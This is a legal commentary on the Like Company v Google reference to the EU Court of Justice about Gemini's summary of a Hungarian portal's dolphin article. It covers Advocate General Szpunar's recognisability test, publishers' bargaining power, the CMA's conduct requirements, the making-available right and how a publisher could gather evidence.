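In December 2025, eleven months before Szpunar's Opinion, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. One of its concerns is that Google may be using articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers appropriately or letting them refuse and still appear in Google Search. This is close to Schrepel's objection, but opening an investigation does not establish an infringement. The concern is also about search engine features, while Like Company is suing over the Gemini chatbot.

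In October 2025 the British authority, the CMA, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on how Google treats other businesses. Going further, on 3 June 2026 it ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. The order covers training and retrieval, both inside the search engine and in services such as Gemini. Google may not demote a website in ordinary search results for using the controls, or retaliate against the publisher in other countries.

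Google had six months, until 3 December 2026, to comply with most of the order. It has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search. A newspaper could then keep its investigations out of AI Overviews but leave its weather page in.

The CMA's findings support Schrepel on bargaining power. The CMA refers to a "bargaining power imbalance between Google and publishers" and expects the new controls to help address it. It said in its announcement that the controls would put publishers in "a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". Publishers would have had less need for such an order if they already had the strong position Szpunar describes.

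Some publishers told the CMA they doubted that even these controls would be enough, because AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page that a publisher may feel unable to opt out. Some of them asked it to speed up its work on fair payment terms. Two respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, said that weak bargaining power had already undermined the EU's press publishers' right. The CMA did not order Google to pay, but said it would monitor whether publishers could secure fair payment and would propose further measures if needed.

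Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. This would have removed the problem Szpunar describes at point 227, since a publisher could have blocked the AI crawler without blocking the search crawler. Google called this an extreme structural remedy. The CMA thought it would be about as effective as better controls but more expensive, partly because small costs for each website add up across Google's whole index. It also pointed out that someone would still have to check that Google did not pass text between the two services internally.

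The CMA's findings concern Google's power in search, so they do not show that publishers are equally weak against every chatbot company. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's bots keeps its place in Google's results, and OpenAI has signed licences with large publishers such as Axel Springer and the Financial Times. Szpunar's claim at point 235 is more plausible for negotiations with companies like OpenAI, and least convincing for Google, the defendant in the case he was advising on.

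Schrepel's criticism weakens the fair-balance argument but does not support implied consent. If publishers depend on Google Search and cannot easily refuse Google's bots, there is even less reason to treat an open website as a free choice to supply Gemini. The Court could therefore adopt point 227 and leave out point 235. Szpunar says at point 4 that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's consequences, and a publisher's dependence on a search engine may be a matter for competition law instead.

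### The freedom to refuse

The Court's judgment of 12 May 2026 in *Meta Platforms Ireland* also counts against implied consent. It protects a publisher's freedom to refuse, which would mean little if publishers gave it up simply by publishing on an open website.

Szpunar's *Streamz* Opinion supports the same conclusion, because he treats reusing an online article as a separate act from putting it online. On this view, a publisher can put an article online without agreeing to let Gemini reuse it.

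Both cases also concern what a country may do to help publishers negotiate. According to the CJEU's press release on *Streamz*, Szpunar considers that a member state may have an authority supervise the negotiations and may require platforms to hand over the information needed to calculate a payment. The publisher must keep that information confidential, and the platform does not have to disclose more than is necessary. This could help a small publisher that does not know how often a chatbot uses its articles.

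The Italian law in the Meta case also forbids platforms to reduce the visibility of a publisher's content in search results during negotiations, which is the risk that makes publishers reluctant to confront Google. But the case also raised concerns about restrictions on businesses' freedom of contract, according to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*, and Szpunar insists in *Streamz* that both sides must remain free not to sign. Google can therefore respond to a request for payment by no longer using the publisher's articles, so the right to refuse earns a publisher money only if Google would rather pay than do without them.

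### The choices open to a small portal

A portal funded by advertising could easily lose more money by blocking Googlebot than it loses to the chatbot. Suppose a portal has 100,000 page views a month and one banner that earns 400 forints per thousand views, the price Like Company's Budapest portal listed for a prominent political advertisement. That is 40,000 forints a month, or about €100. If 60% of the views come through Google Search, blocking Googlebot could cost the portal up to 24,000 forints. If chatbots divert 5% of the views, the portal loses 2,000 forints. The percentages are invented, but chatbots would have to divert a very large share of readers before leaving Google Search made sense.

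Google-Extended avoids that loss and is free to set up. It might bring back a few readers who would otherwise have settled for Gemini's answer, though the portal would also lose any visitors that Gemini's links send it. It would not produce a licence fee or stop Google from using the articles in AI Overviews.

Schrepel's point that Google can turn to another publisher is weaker for local news, because there may be no other publisher. If only balatonkornyeke.hu reported a singer's plans for an aquarium, Gemini could not find them elsewhere. But few people ask about such plans, so Google loses little if Gemini cannot answer. A local portal may therefore be unable to sell Google even its exclusive articles. It may do better through a collecting society that negotiates for many publishers at once, since Google would find it harder to do without all of them.

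The portal would also benefit from knowing how many readers it is losing. The British order requires Google to tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features and how often users click on it, according to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a summary of the rules. Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher will not see which sends it more visitors. The combined figures would still be better evidence about lost traffic than anything Szpunar cites.

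The order protects publishers from any country, but only where Google shows its AI answers to users in the UK. Balatonkornyeke.hu could therefore keep an article out of answers shown to a reader in London, but not out of those shown in Hungary. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in June 2026 (*Az Egyesült Királyság rálépett a Google nyakára*) that Google plans to extend its new opt-out for AI search to the rest of the world after testing it in the UK. It was not then clear when publishers in Hungary would get it.

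## Whether Gemini's answer copied the dolphin article

If Like Company did not consent to Gemini's use of its articles, Google needs the chatbot's answers to fall outside the press publishers' right. A chatbot can access an article lawfully and still infringe that right in its answer. In Szpunar's view, this happens when the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's form of expression that someone who has read the answer no longer needs the original.

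An answer infringes only if it meets both parts of this test. A chatbot that reports only an article's facts has not copied the article, even if no reader goes on to open it. It also does not infringe by borrowing one vivid phrase from a long article, because anyone who wants the story still has to open the article.

### Facts and the way of telling them

A single sentence can contain both fact and expression. A singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton is a fact, and so is how long he has had it. But a reporter might open with the singer looking at an empty lake, mention the plan only in the third paragraph and close with a joke about the water temperature. Another reporter with the same facts would probably choose differently, so these choices are part of the form of expression.

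A plain notice leaves little room for such choices. If it says only that the library will close at four on Friday, anyone reporting the news has to use similar wording. The publisher would then struggle to show that a chatbot had taken anything except the fact.

Quotations are harder to classify. What a singer told a reporter is a fact about the singer, and the words are his, not the portal's. But a long interview consists mostly of quotations, and a chatbot that repeated them at length would give readers as little reason to open the article as one that copied the reporter's own prose.

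The Court of Justice has relied on recognisability before. In *Pelham* (2019), a German music producer looped about two seconds of a recording by the band Kraftwerk. The Court held that even a very short sample reproduces part of a recording, unless the musician has altered it so much that listeners cannot recognise it. The record producer's right resembles the press publishers' right because both protect an investment and, unlike copyright, neither requires creativity.

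In *Pelham*, however, the Court did not ask whether the new song could replace Kraftwerk's. Szpunar, who also advised the Court in that case, adds this condition for press articles, which makes infringement harder to prove.

### Why paraphrase is not a defence

According to Rijo's report on the Opinion, changing the words does not by itself make an answer lawful. The InfoSoc Directive supports this view because it covers reproduction in any form. The purpose of the right supports it too, because a language model can reword an article in seconds, and a right limited to identical wording would offer little protection against a chatbot.

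The Budapest court asked only about answers with text "partially identical" to a publisher's page. But an answer can meet Szpunar's test without repeating a single sentence, and some identical text may not be enough to meet it.

It is hard to believe that a resemblance is a coincidence when the chatbot has just retrieved the article. Google could still argue that it is, since the model "constructs text probabilistically", as its lawyer Albrecht Conrad said at the hearing, according to Hong's report for Courthouse News.

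German courts have considered a similar problem with summaries written by people. Perlentaucher, an online culture magazine, summarised book reviews from two national newspapers and licensed the summaries to online bookshops. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that such a summary is normally lawful if its author uses their own words, but can infringe copyright if it copies the review's most distinctive phrases. The case went back to the appeal court in Frankfurt, which found that some of the summaries did infringe.

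Book reviews contain more distinctive phrasing than most news reports, so summaries of news should infringe copyright less often. The German case also concerned copyright, and neither court asked whether the summaries replaced the reviews. The case does show that judges can separate a text's content from its expression without a fixed word limit.

### How much a chatbot may quote

The publisher's right doesn't cover very short extracts, so a chatbot may repeat a headline or a brief phrase word for word. That exclusion and Szpunar's test are both based on concern for the publisher's investment, since an answer that lets people do without the article is much more likely to undermine that investment than a few copied words are.

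Some answers fall in between. If a chatbot copied four sentences from a 3,000-word investigation, that would probably be more than a very short extract, which suggests that the publisher may object. But the four sentences could not replace the investigation for readers, so the answer would not meet the test as the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises it in its press release. The publisher could reply that the InfoSoc Directive covers copying "in part" and does not require the copy to replace the original. The judges may need to settle this point if they adopt the test.

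Szpunar's test gives long texts less protection, which Like Company wanted to avoid. Sixty copied words can replace a ninety-word item, but a chatbot could copy several hundred words from a long investigation and still leave readers a reason to read the original. The test therefore helps local portals, whose short items are easy to replace, more than newspapers that publish long reporting.

The test also lets a chatbot freely use far more of an article than its title, which is the most that Like Company would allow. The chatbot may summarise everything the article reports, at any length, as long as it does not retell the article in a recognisable way.

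A summary made only of facts therefore does not need Google's defence about very short extracts. The exclusion matters when a chatbot quotes.

### What Gemini wrote

For more than a year, commentators had to discuss the dolphin answer without seeing it. Guadamuz pointed out in the TechnoLlama blog post *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU* that the reference describes the answer but does not reproduce it. Descriptions of the answer varied a good deal. According to heise online's *Text generation*, the publisher accused Google of a more or less verbatim summary. Bonadio wrote that the answer accurately summarized the article's key information.

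The Opinion gives a different picture. In the passage that Rijo quotes, Szpunar writes that the summary contained "a series of statements finding no basis in that publication", including the pool, its size and the public's reaction. The table sorts what is known of the answer:

| Kind of material | What the answer contained | Effect on the claim of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the article | The singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, which the user had already mentioned in the prompt | Anyone may repeat them |
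| Wording or structure from the article | None apparent, in Szpunar's view | This is what Like Company would need to show |
| Matter found nowhere in the article | A special pool on the Tihany peninsula; its length of 25 metres, width of 15 and depth of 5; its volume of 1,000 cubic metres; critics' fears that the dolphins would not adapt and that construction would harm the environment | Gemini cannot have copied it from the article |

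The pool's measurements are inconsistent. A pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep holds 1,875 cubic metres of water, but Gemini gave a volume of 1,000. That volume would require an average depth of about 2.7 metres, which is possible if, for instance, the floor sloped. A model that predicts plausible numbers one after another can easily produce such a mismatch, but reporters also make arithmetic mistakes.

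The article mentioned an aquarium beside the lake, and a dolphin aquarium would contain something like a pool, so Gemini departed from the article less by mentioning a pool than by giving its dimensions. The invented critics are a more serious departure, because the article reported no public controversy.

Szpunar concludes that the answer does not appear to meet his test, but he leaves the decision to the Budapest court. That court can compare the article and the answer in Hungarian, which matters because a translation can hide borrowed phrasing. To reach a different result, it would have to find a good deal of borrowed expression in the part of the answer that Gemini did not invent.

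### What the invented details do to the claim

The details Gemini invented help Google because they reduce how much of the answer could be a copy of the article. Like Company cannot claim, for example, that a sentence about a pool in Tihany reproduces an article that never mentioned one.

But invention is not a general defence. If a chatbot closely retells an article for three paragraphs and invents a fourth, the first three still reproduce the article. A court should therefore set the invented material aside and apply the test to what remains. In the dolphin answer, that seems to be little more than the singer's plan.

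The second half of the test, whether a reader can do without the original, is harder to apply to a false answer. A user who believes Gemini's answer about the pool at Tihany may feel informed and never visit the portal, but still needs the article to find out what the singer said. The second half could therefore be judged by what readers do or by what they have learned. The choice makes no difference in this case, because an answer that does not reuse the article's expression fails the first half of the test anyway.

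False details can also harm a publisher's reputation. The user had asked for a summary of an article on balatonkornyeke.hu, so readers of the answer could reasonably think the portal had reported on angry critics and a thousand cubic metres of water. If the details were ridiculous enough, they might trust the portal less. The press publishers' right does not cover this harm, because it protects a publication against unauthorised use, not misdescription. Like Company would have to rely on other rules, such as those on reputation or unfair competition.

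In a United States lawsuit against the AI company Cohere, publishers including Forbes and the Guardian made the two complaints under different laws. They relied on copyright for Cohere's summaries of their articles and on trademark law for invented articles that its system attributed to them. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss either claim. She considered it plausible that some summaries had gone beyond the facts and followed the articles' expression. Her decision only let the case continue, but it drew much the same distinction as Szpunar does.

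Gemini could have correctly reported the singer's plan for an aquarium and his twenty-year dream, in its own words, without infringing any rights. The rule therefore does not penalise accuracy, although it is uncomfortable that Google does better under it because its chatbot got the story wrong.

### An answer that would infringe

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a local news site publishes this short item:

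> At five in the morning, the only light in the harbour is Ilona's torch. She is scraping rust from a steamer that nobody has sailed since 1974, and she talks to it the way other people talk to an old dog. The town calls her mad, but she points out that it said the same about the railway.

A chatbot could lawfully tell a user that a woman called Ilona is restoring a steamer that last sailed in 1974, and that people in the town doubt her sanity. These are facts in the item that another reporter could have learned by visiting the harbour.

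Now suppose the chatbot gives this answer instead:

> Before dawn, Ilona is alone in the harbour with a torch, chipping rust off a steamer that has been idle since 1974 and chatting to it as if it were an ageing pet. Locals think she has lost her mind, but she notes that they once thought the railway was mad too.

The answer repeats almost none of the article's phrases, but it opens with the same scene, makes the same comparison and ends on the same joke. Anyone who had read the article would recognise it immediately. The answer also gives other readers the whole item, so they have no reason to open the page. Under Szpunar's test, it would very probably infringe the publisher's right, and adding a false sentence about the height of the funnel would not change that.

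The result would be less clear if those lines opened a 2,000-word profile. The retelling would be just as recognisable, but most of the profile would remain unread, so the publisher would struggle to meet the second half of the test.

Most chatbot answers about the news fall between these two. A chatbot is more likely to retell an article closely, following its order and emphasis, when a user asks for a summary of that article than when the user asks a general question and the chatbot combines five sources. The dolphin prompt was of the first kind, and Gemini's answer avoided copying the article's expression partly because so much of the answer was wrong.

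### The visit a summary can cost

Publishers have a serious objection, which is that a reader who learns from Gemini that a singer wants an aquarium may not want to know more. The portal then earns nothing from that reader, whether Gemini copied the article's style or only listed its facts. If the right exists to protect publishers' investment, it seems odd to judge an answer by how it is written.

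The objection is even stronger for expensive reporting. A newspaper may spend months finding out how long patients wait for operations and an afternoon writing the article. Finding the facts accounts for nearly all of the cost, but Szpunar's test protects the writing better than the facts, which a chatbot may take.

Some evidence suggests that short summaries reduce visits. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google result pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for certain kinds of question. The study also concerned AI Overviews, not Gemini. Even so, it gives publishers better support than the dolphin answer does, and it casts some doubt on Szpunar's suggestion at point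 233 that chatbots may complement the press.

Schrepel makes a related criticism of the Opinion's order of reasoning. Szpunar first decides what the right covers and then describes the market that results. An economist would begin with each side's bargaining position and interpret the right in that light. Under Schrepel's approach, the number of readers who stop at a factual summary would influence how broadly a court interprets the right, whereas under Szpunar's it matters only once the chatbot has reused the article's expression.

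The reply is that a right over facts would apply to much more than chatbots. Newspapers constantly pick up stories from each other, and each rewritten report can take some readers from the first paper. EU law treats an online newspaper funded by advertising as a provider of online services, so a rival newspaper could be sued under Article 15 as easily as Google.

Like Company itself might not welcome a right that let publishers control the facts in their stories. In his blog post, Guadamuz wrote that the company's articles appear to be short summaries of stories from other news organisations. Bonadio describes the dolphin article differently, as unique to the portal and containing details that other outlets had not widely reported. Both could be right, since a portal that mostly summarises other outlets' stories can still publish an original one. But if Guadamuz's impression is accurate,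 other publishers could use the same right against balatonkornyeke.hu.

A law could protect fresh news for a short time. In 1918 the US Supreme Court allowed the Associated Press to stop a competing agency from taking its war reports from early newspaper editions and selling them to papers elsewhere. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that news, once published, becomes "free as the air to common use". American courts have since limited the majority's rule to narrow circumstances. The EU legislature took a similar view to Brandeis, writing in the Directive's preamble that the press publishers' right should not extend to mere facts.

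Szpunar's position is therefore the better reading of the Directive, even if publishers are right about the lost visits. Those losses are a reason to change the law, for example by introducing a payment for the use of news in chatbots, and the legislature is better placed than a court to design it. If courts protected facts under the present Directive, the first publisher of a story would control who else may tell it online. Protecting a local portal's advertising income does not justify that control, which would probably benefit large publishers more than small ones because large publishers break more stories.

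### Who gains from the test

Reuters reported the Opinion as a setback for Google, while Rijo thought its conclusions partly favoured each side. Rijo's description fits the question of copying better. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that rewriting is always safe, but he accepts the distinction between an article and the facts in it, on which Google's defence of the dolphin answer depends. The resulting rule could help Like Company against other answers, but probably not against the one it chose as its example.

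The German trade site KIberblick took the test to mean that chatbots may summarise an article's facts but not retell it close to its text. It advised developers to have their systems summarise facts and link to the source instead of repeating longer passages word for word or nearly so. The advice is sensible but slightly too cautious about short quotations, which the Directive allows, and it doesn't cover an answer that follows an article's structure in entirely new words.

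That kind of answer will cause most of the disagreement. Two judges could easily differ on whether a 150-word summary of a 579-word article retells it recognisably, and neither Google nor a publisher can predict which view a court will take.

Szpunar's test does have the practical advantage that a court can apply it to an answer without a detailed theory of how language models work. In its comment on the case, the European Copyright Society warned that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could keep society from realising the benefits of AI. To apply the test, the court needs the article and the answer, which a publisher can save with a screenshot.

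## Making articles available to the public, and Google's responsibility

Like Company accuses Google of making its articles available to the public as well as copying them. Szpunar uses his recognisability test to decide whether a single answer copies an article, but for making available he also considers repetition. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, a chatbot infringes the right of making available, as a rule, when an article's form of expression is "systematically" recognisable in its answers to users' queries about that article. One close retelling could therefore infringe the right of reproduction but not the right of making available.

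### One answer, many possible users

In EU law, a public consists of the people who could get access to a work, including those who do so one after another. Gemini may therefore be making articles available to a public even though it gives each answer to one person in a private chat. In *SGAE v Rafael Hoteles* (2006), which concerned televisions in hotel rooms, the Court of Justice treated the guests as a public partly because new guests keep replacing the old ones. In *ITV Broadcasting v TVCatchup* (2013), a company streamed television over the internet through a separate connection to each viewer. The Court considered the separate connections irrelevant because a large number of people could still watch the same programme.

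A television programme, however, is the same for everyone who watches it, whereas Gemini generates each answer on request. Two people who type the same question may get different answers, because the model chooses among likely next words with some randomness and the search may return different pages. One close retelling of an article shows what one user received, but another user might get only the facts.

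If nearly everyone who asks about an article receives its form of expression, the article is available through the chatbot almost as if Google had stored it there for visitors. This is probably the best reason to require a pattern, because Article 3(2) of the InfoSoc Directive concerns what people can access when they choose to, and a regular pattern of answers shows what anyone who asks Gemini can get.

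João Pedro Quintais, in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), locates the rule at points 210 to 216 and in the conclusion at point 240. He adds that the chatbot must make the article available in the relevant EU territory, which in this lawsuit is Hungary. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* had already suggested that AI output offered through public interfaces may trigger the authors' broader right of communication to the public. Szpunar's rule is more demanding, because a public chatbot infringes only if its answers follow the article closely and regularly.

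The word "systematically" does not specify how often Gemini must retell articles closely. Suppose a million people ask about an article and Gemini retells it closely in one answer out of a thousand. The retelling then reaches a thousand people, easily enough to count as a public, but it would be hard to call the copying systematic when 999 out of every 1,000 answers do not copy the article. The share of answers that copy therefore seems a better measure than their number.

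Quintais points out that the European Copyright Society proposed no comparable test. The Society's caution about the uncertain facts is reasonable here, because the judges would be defining a pattern of answers in a case where only one answer is publicly known.

### Whether Gemini reaches a new public

Google's argument that answers about an open portal reach no new public comes from *Svensson* (2014). Swedish journalists had objected to a service that gave its clients links to the journalists' articles on the website of the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*. The Court held that the links made the articles available, but that communicating a work again by the same technical means requires permission only if it reaches a new public, meaning people the rightholder did not have in mind when authorising the original publication. The links reached no new public because the newspaper's site was open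 to everyone.

The Court added in *Svensson* that a link reaches a new public if it lets people get around restrictions that limit a page to subscribers. Google therefore cannot rely on its objection for articles behind a paywall.

*Renckhoff* (2018) is a serious problem for Google even when articles are on open websites. A pupil in Germany downloaded a photograph of Córdoba from an open travel website and used it in a school presentation, which the school then put on its own website. The Court held that the school had reached a new public, because the photographer had only visitors to the travel site in mind. It distinguished this from linking, because a link stops working when the rightholder takes the picture down, whereas a copy on another server stays online and leaves the rightholder with less control.

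A Gemini answer that closely retells an article is more like the school's website than like a link, because the user reads the text within Google's service and does not need to visit the publisher's site, even if Gemini puts a link beside the text. Google could reply that a publisher keeps more control than the photographer did, because Gemini can no longer retrieve an article once the publisher deletes it and Google's index is updated. That difference is real, but it affects only later answers, since a user who already has the retelling can still read it.

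The publisher could also answer Google's objection by arguing that Gemini uses a different technical means from the original publication. In *TVCatchup*, the Court did not look for a new public because the company had taken terrestrial broadcasts and sent them over the internet. Someone who uses a different technical means from the original needs permission even if they reach the same people. Hacker's view is that a chatbot counts as a different means, but *Svensson* makes this harder to accept, since the Court treated the newspaper's website and the linking service as using the same means, the internet, which Gemini also uses. *Renckhoff* supports the publisher without requiring a different means, because the travel site and the school's site both used the internet.

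Szpunar treats the two conditions as alternatives, under a heading about whether "specific technical means are employed, or a new public is addressed". His rule on systematic answers can apply to an open website only if at least one condition is met there. If neither were, publishers without a paywall could never use the right against a chatbot. This reading fits his view in *Streamz* that reusing an online article is a separate act from publishing it. Bonadio disagrees about the new public, but he was defending short paraphrased summaries, most of which would be lawful under Szpunar's recognisability test.

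### Whether prediction makes a difference

In the second half of question 1, the Budapest court asks whether it matters that a chatbot merely predicts the next word. According to Quintais, Szpunar answers that a predictive process does not in itself exclude the press publishers' right.

After the Opinion, a Google spokesperson said that Gemini learns in order to produce original content instead of reproducing existing works, according to AFP's *IA* (2026).

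A model that predicts one word at a time can reproduce an article word for word or produce different wording. When Gemini has retrieved an article, the article's text is part of the model's input and can make the same words much more likely in the answer. If the model gives each successive word of a 60-word news item a probability of 99%, the chance that it reproduces the whole item exactly is 0.99^60, or about 55%. If the probability of each word is 90%, the chance falls to about one in 550, although many of the other answers would probably still follow the item closely.

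A court therefore cannot tell from how Gemini generates text whether a particular answer copies an article. The InfoSoc Directive also supports Szpunar's view, because it makes no exception for text that a machine generates one word at a time.

Because Gemini generates its answers by prediction, they vary, so a publisher needs more than one answer to show that a retelling was not a fluke.

### Who acts when the user names the article

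Question 4 concerns who carries out the reproduction. The person who asked about the dolphins chose the article, and Gemini would not have summarised it without that request. Google could compare Gemini to a photocopier in a shop, where the customer decides what to copy.

Whether Google or the user is responsible matters because Article 15 does not apply to private or non-commercial uses by individual users. If only the person typing the prompt were responsible, Gemini could retell an article in full and the publisher might have nobody to sue.

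The Court rejected a similar argument in *VCAST* (2017). VCAST let viewers in Italy choose a television programme, then picked up the broadcast with its own antennas and recorded it in the viewer's cloud storage. The company relied on the exception for private copying, but the Court held that it was also giving its customers access to the programmes, for which it needed permission. Gemini does something similar when a prompt only names an article, because the user supplies the name and Google's system finds the text.

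Gemini is more like a photocopier when the user pastes the whole article into the chat. The user already has the text, so Gemini doesn't give them access to anything new. Gemini's retelling could still be a reproduction, but the publisher would have a weaker case for holding Google responsible for it.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, partly because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had designed and trained the models. The dolphin prompt was also simple, but Gemini presumably retrieved the article, whereas OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics.

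Szpunar would hold a chatbot provider responsible if the acts of use are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

The wording about measures closely follows the Court's ruling in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which concerned videos and files that users uploaded without permission. A platform normally does not communicate such material to the public itself. But it does if it knows, or ought to know, that users generally share protected material illegally on its service and fails to take the technical measures a reasonably diligent operator would take. KIberblick describes Szpunar's standard in similar terms.

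This standard is generous to Google, because Google's system selects the page, copies its text and writes the answer, whereas YouTube did not choose the videos that people uploaded. But Google cannot check every answer before a user sees it, so some allowance for careful design makes sense if the alternative is liability for every rare failure.

The meaning of "inherent in its business model" is less clear. An app that sells subscribers a close retelling of every story in the morning paper would qualify. Gemini is a harder case because its service includes retrieving news but doesn't require retelling articles closely. If any use of an article counts, Google is responsible whenever Gemini retrieves one, but if only close retelling counts, Google can probably avoid meeting this condition by having Gemini report facts instead.

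Szpunar's favourable remark about Google's safeguards suggests the narrower meaning, at least for answers, because those safeguards would make little difference if Google were responsible for every answer. The technical reproductions made during retrieval are different, because Google cannot retrieve an article without copying at least part of it, and a user who asks a question has no control over how the bot gets past a paywall.

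### Google's safeguards

Schrepel reports that Szpunar, in his brief guidance for the Budapest court at the end of the Opinion, says Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place (point 238). If that court agreed, Like Company could hold Google responsible for a close retelling only by showing that such retellings were inherent in Google's business model.

There is little evidence for Szpunar's remark, and his "seems" is appropriately cautious. None of the four questions concerns safeguards, and in a preliminary reference the Court of Justice normally relies on the national court's account and the parties' submissions rather than taking evidence itself. The dolphin answer does not show that the safeguards work, since it may have avoided copying only because so much of it was made up.

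According to AFP, Google responded to the Opinion by pointing to its controls for publishers, including an opt-out. An opt-out can keep an article out of Gemini's answers altogether, but it does not stop Gemini from closely retelling articles whose publishers have not opted out. Counting robots.txt as a sufficient safeguard would also be odd, because the Advocate General accepts at point 227 that publishers may avoid using it for fear of losing their place in search results.

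Google has described other measures that are more relevant. In 2023 it told Bard's users that it had designed Bard to limit the chances of replicating existing content at length, and that Bard would cite any web page it quoted at length. Google's developer documentation lists "recitation" as one reason Gemini may stop writing an answer, which can happen when the text resembles existing material too closely.

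Such measures work best against repeated wording, but Szpunar's test also covers a retelling in new words. A filter that checked only for matching phrases would probably miss the invented answer about Ilona and her steamer.

KIberblick points out that the Opinion does not specify which measures are appropriate. The site suggests instructing the chatbot not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing the answer with the original. A limit on length would do little to protect a local portal, because a chatbot can retell a three-sentence item in three sentences. Comparison is more promising if it covers the order and imagery of the text as well as its words. A second language model could make this comparison before the user sees the answer, but it would add some delay and computing cost.

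The most direct way for a publisher to challenge point 238 would be to test Gemini. If most answers about an article retell it closely, Google's safeguards are not effective. The publisher should also ask when Google introduced each measure, since a filter added in 2025 is no defence for an answer Bard gave in 2023. Google presumably tests its own safeguards, and a court could ask to see the results.

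Complaining to Google about particular answers would also help a publisher. Under the *YouTube* ruling, a platform can become responsible if it knows about a specific infringement and does not act promptly. If the judges apply that rule to chatbots, a publisher could send Google ten answers that closely retell its articles, then ask Gemini the same questions a month later. If the new answers were just as close, Google would find it difficult to argue that its measures were credible.

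Good safeguards could also reduce what publishers earn from the Opinion. Natalia Lener-Bobek, a Polish technology lawyer quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), expects chatbot companies to need licences because their services depend on fresh news. But under Szpunar's test, a company whose chatbot takes only facts from open websites would not need a licence for its answers. Her prediction is more likely to hold for paywalled articles, or if companies want their chatbots to quote at length.

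### What would show a pattern

Like Company alleges "continual use" of its publications, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on Copyright Rules Applying to AI Chatbot* (2025). The only publicly known example is Gemini's answer about the dolphins. Even if the Budapest court disagreed with Szpunar and found that this answer copied the article, one infringing answer to one user could support the reproduction claim but would not show that Gemini systematically made the article available.

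To show a pattern, a publisher would need to ask Gemini about the same article many times, in the ways an ordinary reader might. It could ask for a summary in some prompts, and in others ask what happened or what a person in the story said. Each test should start in a new conversation, because earlier messages influence later answers. The publisher should save every answer with its date and the sources Gemini cited.

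A publisher that tests Gemini should also keep the answers that do not closely retell its articles. If Gemini closely retells an article in only 5% of its answers, a publisher that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one close retelling. In its dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI complained in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to obtain the passages it relied on. A complete record would protect a publisher against that objection.

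Some invented results show how the two rights could come apart, assuming that Google is responsible for the answers:

| Test result | Reproduction | Making available |
|---|---|---|
| One of 50 answers about an article retells it closely | Infringed by that answer | Probably not infringed |
| 45 of 50 answers about an article retell it closely | Infringed by those 45 answers | Very probably infringed |
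| One of 50 answers about each of 20 articles retells it closely | Infringed by 20 answers | Doubtful, because no single article appears regularly |
| Gemini retells an article closely only when the user asks it to follow the text sentence by sentence | Infringed by those answers | Uncertain, because ordinary questions do not produce the retelling |

The third result matters for Like Company because its complaint covers many articles. Szpunar's rule concerns how regularly answers reproduce the expression of the particular publication that users ask about. Isolated retellings of 20 articles would greatly strengthen the allegation of continuous copying, but they would not show that any one of them was generally available through Gemini.

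A local portal may also have very few readers who ask a chatbot about its stories, and perhaps only one person ever asked Gemini about the singer's dolphins. In *SCF v Del Corso* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a dentist who played music to patients was not communicating it to the public, partly because the patients were so few. But anyone in Hungary could use Gemini, so Like Company could argue that the number of people who could have asked matters more than the number who did. Test prompts would be good evidence for that argument if someone ran them at the time.

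Like Company needs Gemini answers saved during the period covered by its lawsuit, since it cannot recreate them with today's Gemini. Users' chat histories may not help much, because Google deletes conversations after 18 months by default. A chat from 31 May 2024 would have been deleted by the end of November 2025 unless the user had changed the setting or saved a copy.

Google's records are the other possible source of evidence. The EU's 2004 enforcement directive lets member states accept a reasonable sample of a substantial number of copies as enough evidence to request disclosure. A collection of saved answers might qualify, but the dolphin answer alone hardly could. American courts can order much larger disclosures. In November 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* case told OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Like Company would need far fewer, since a search for prompts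 that named its portals or the subjects of its articles could show whether other users had received close retellings.
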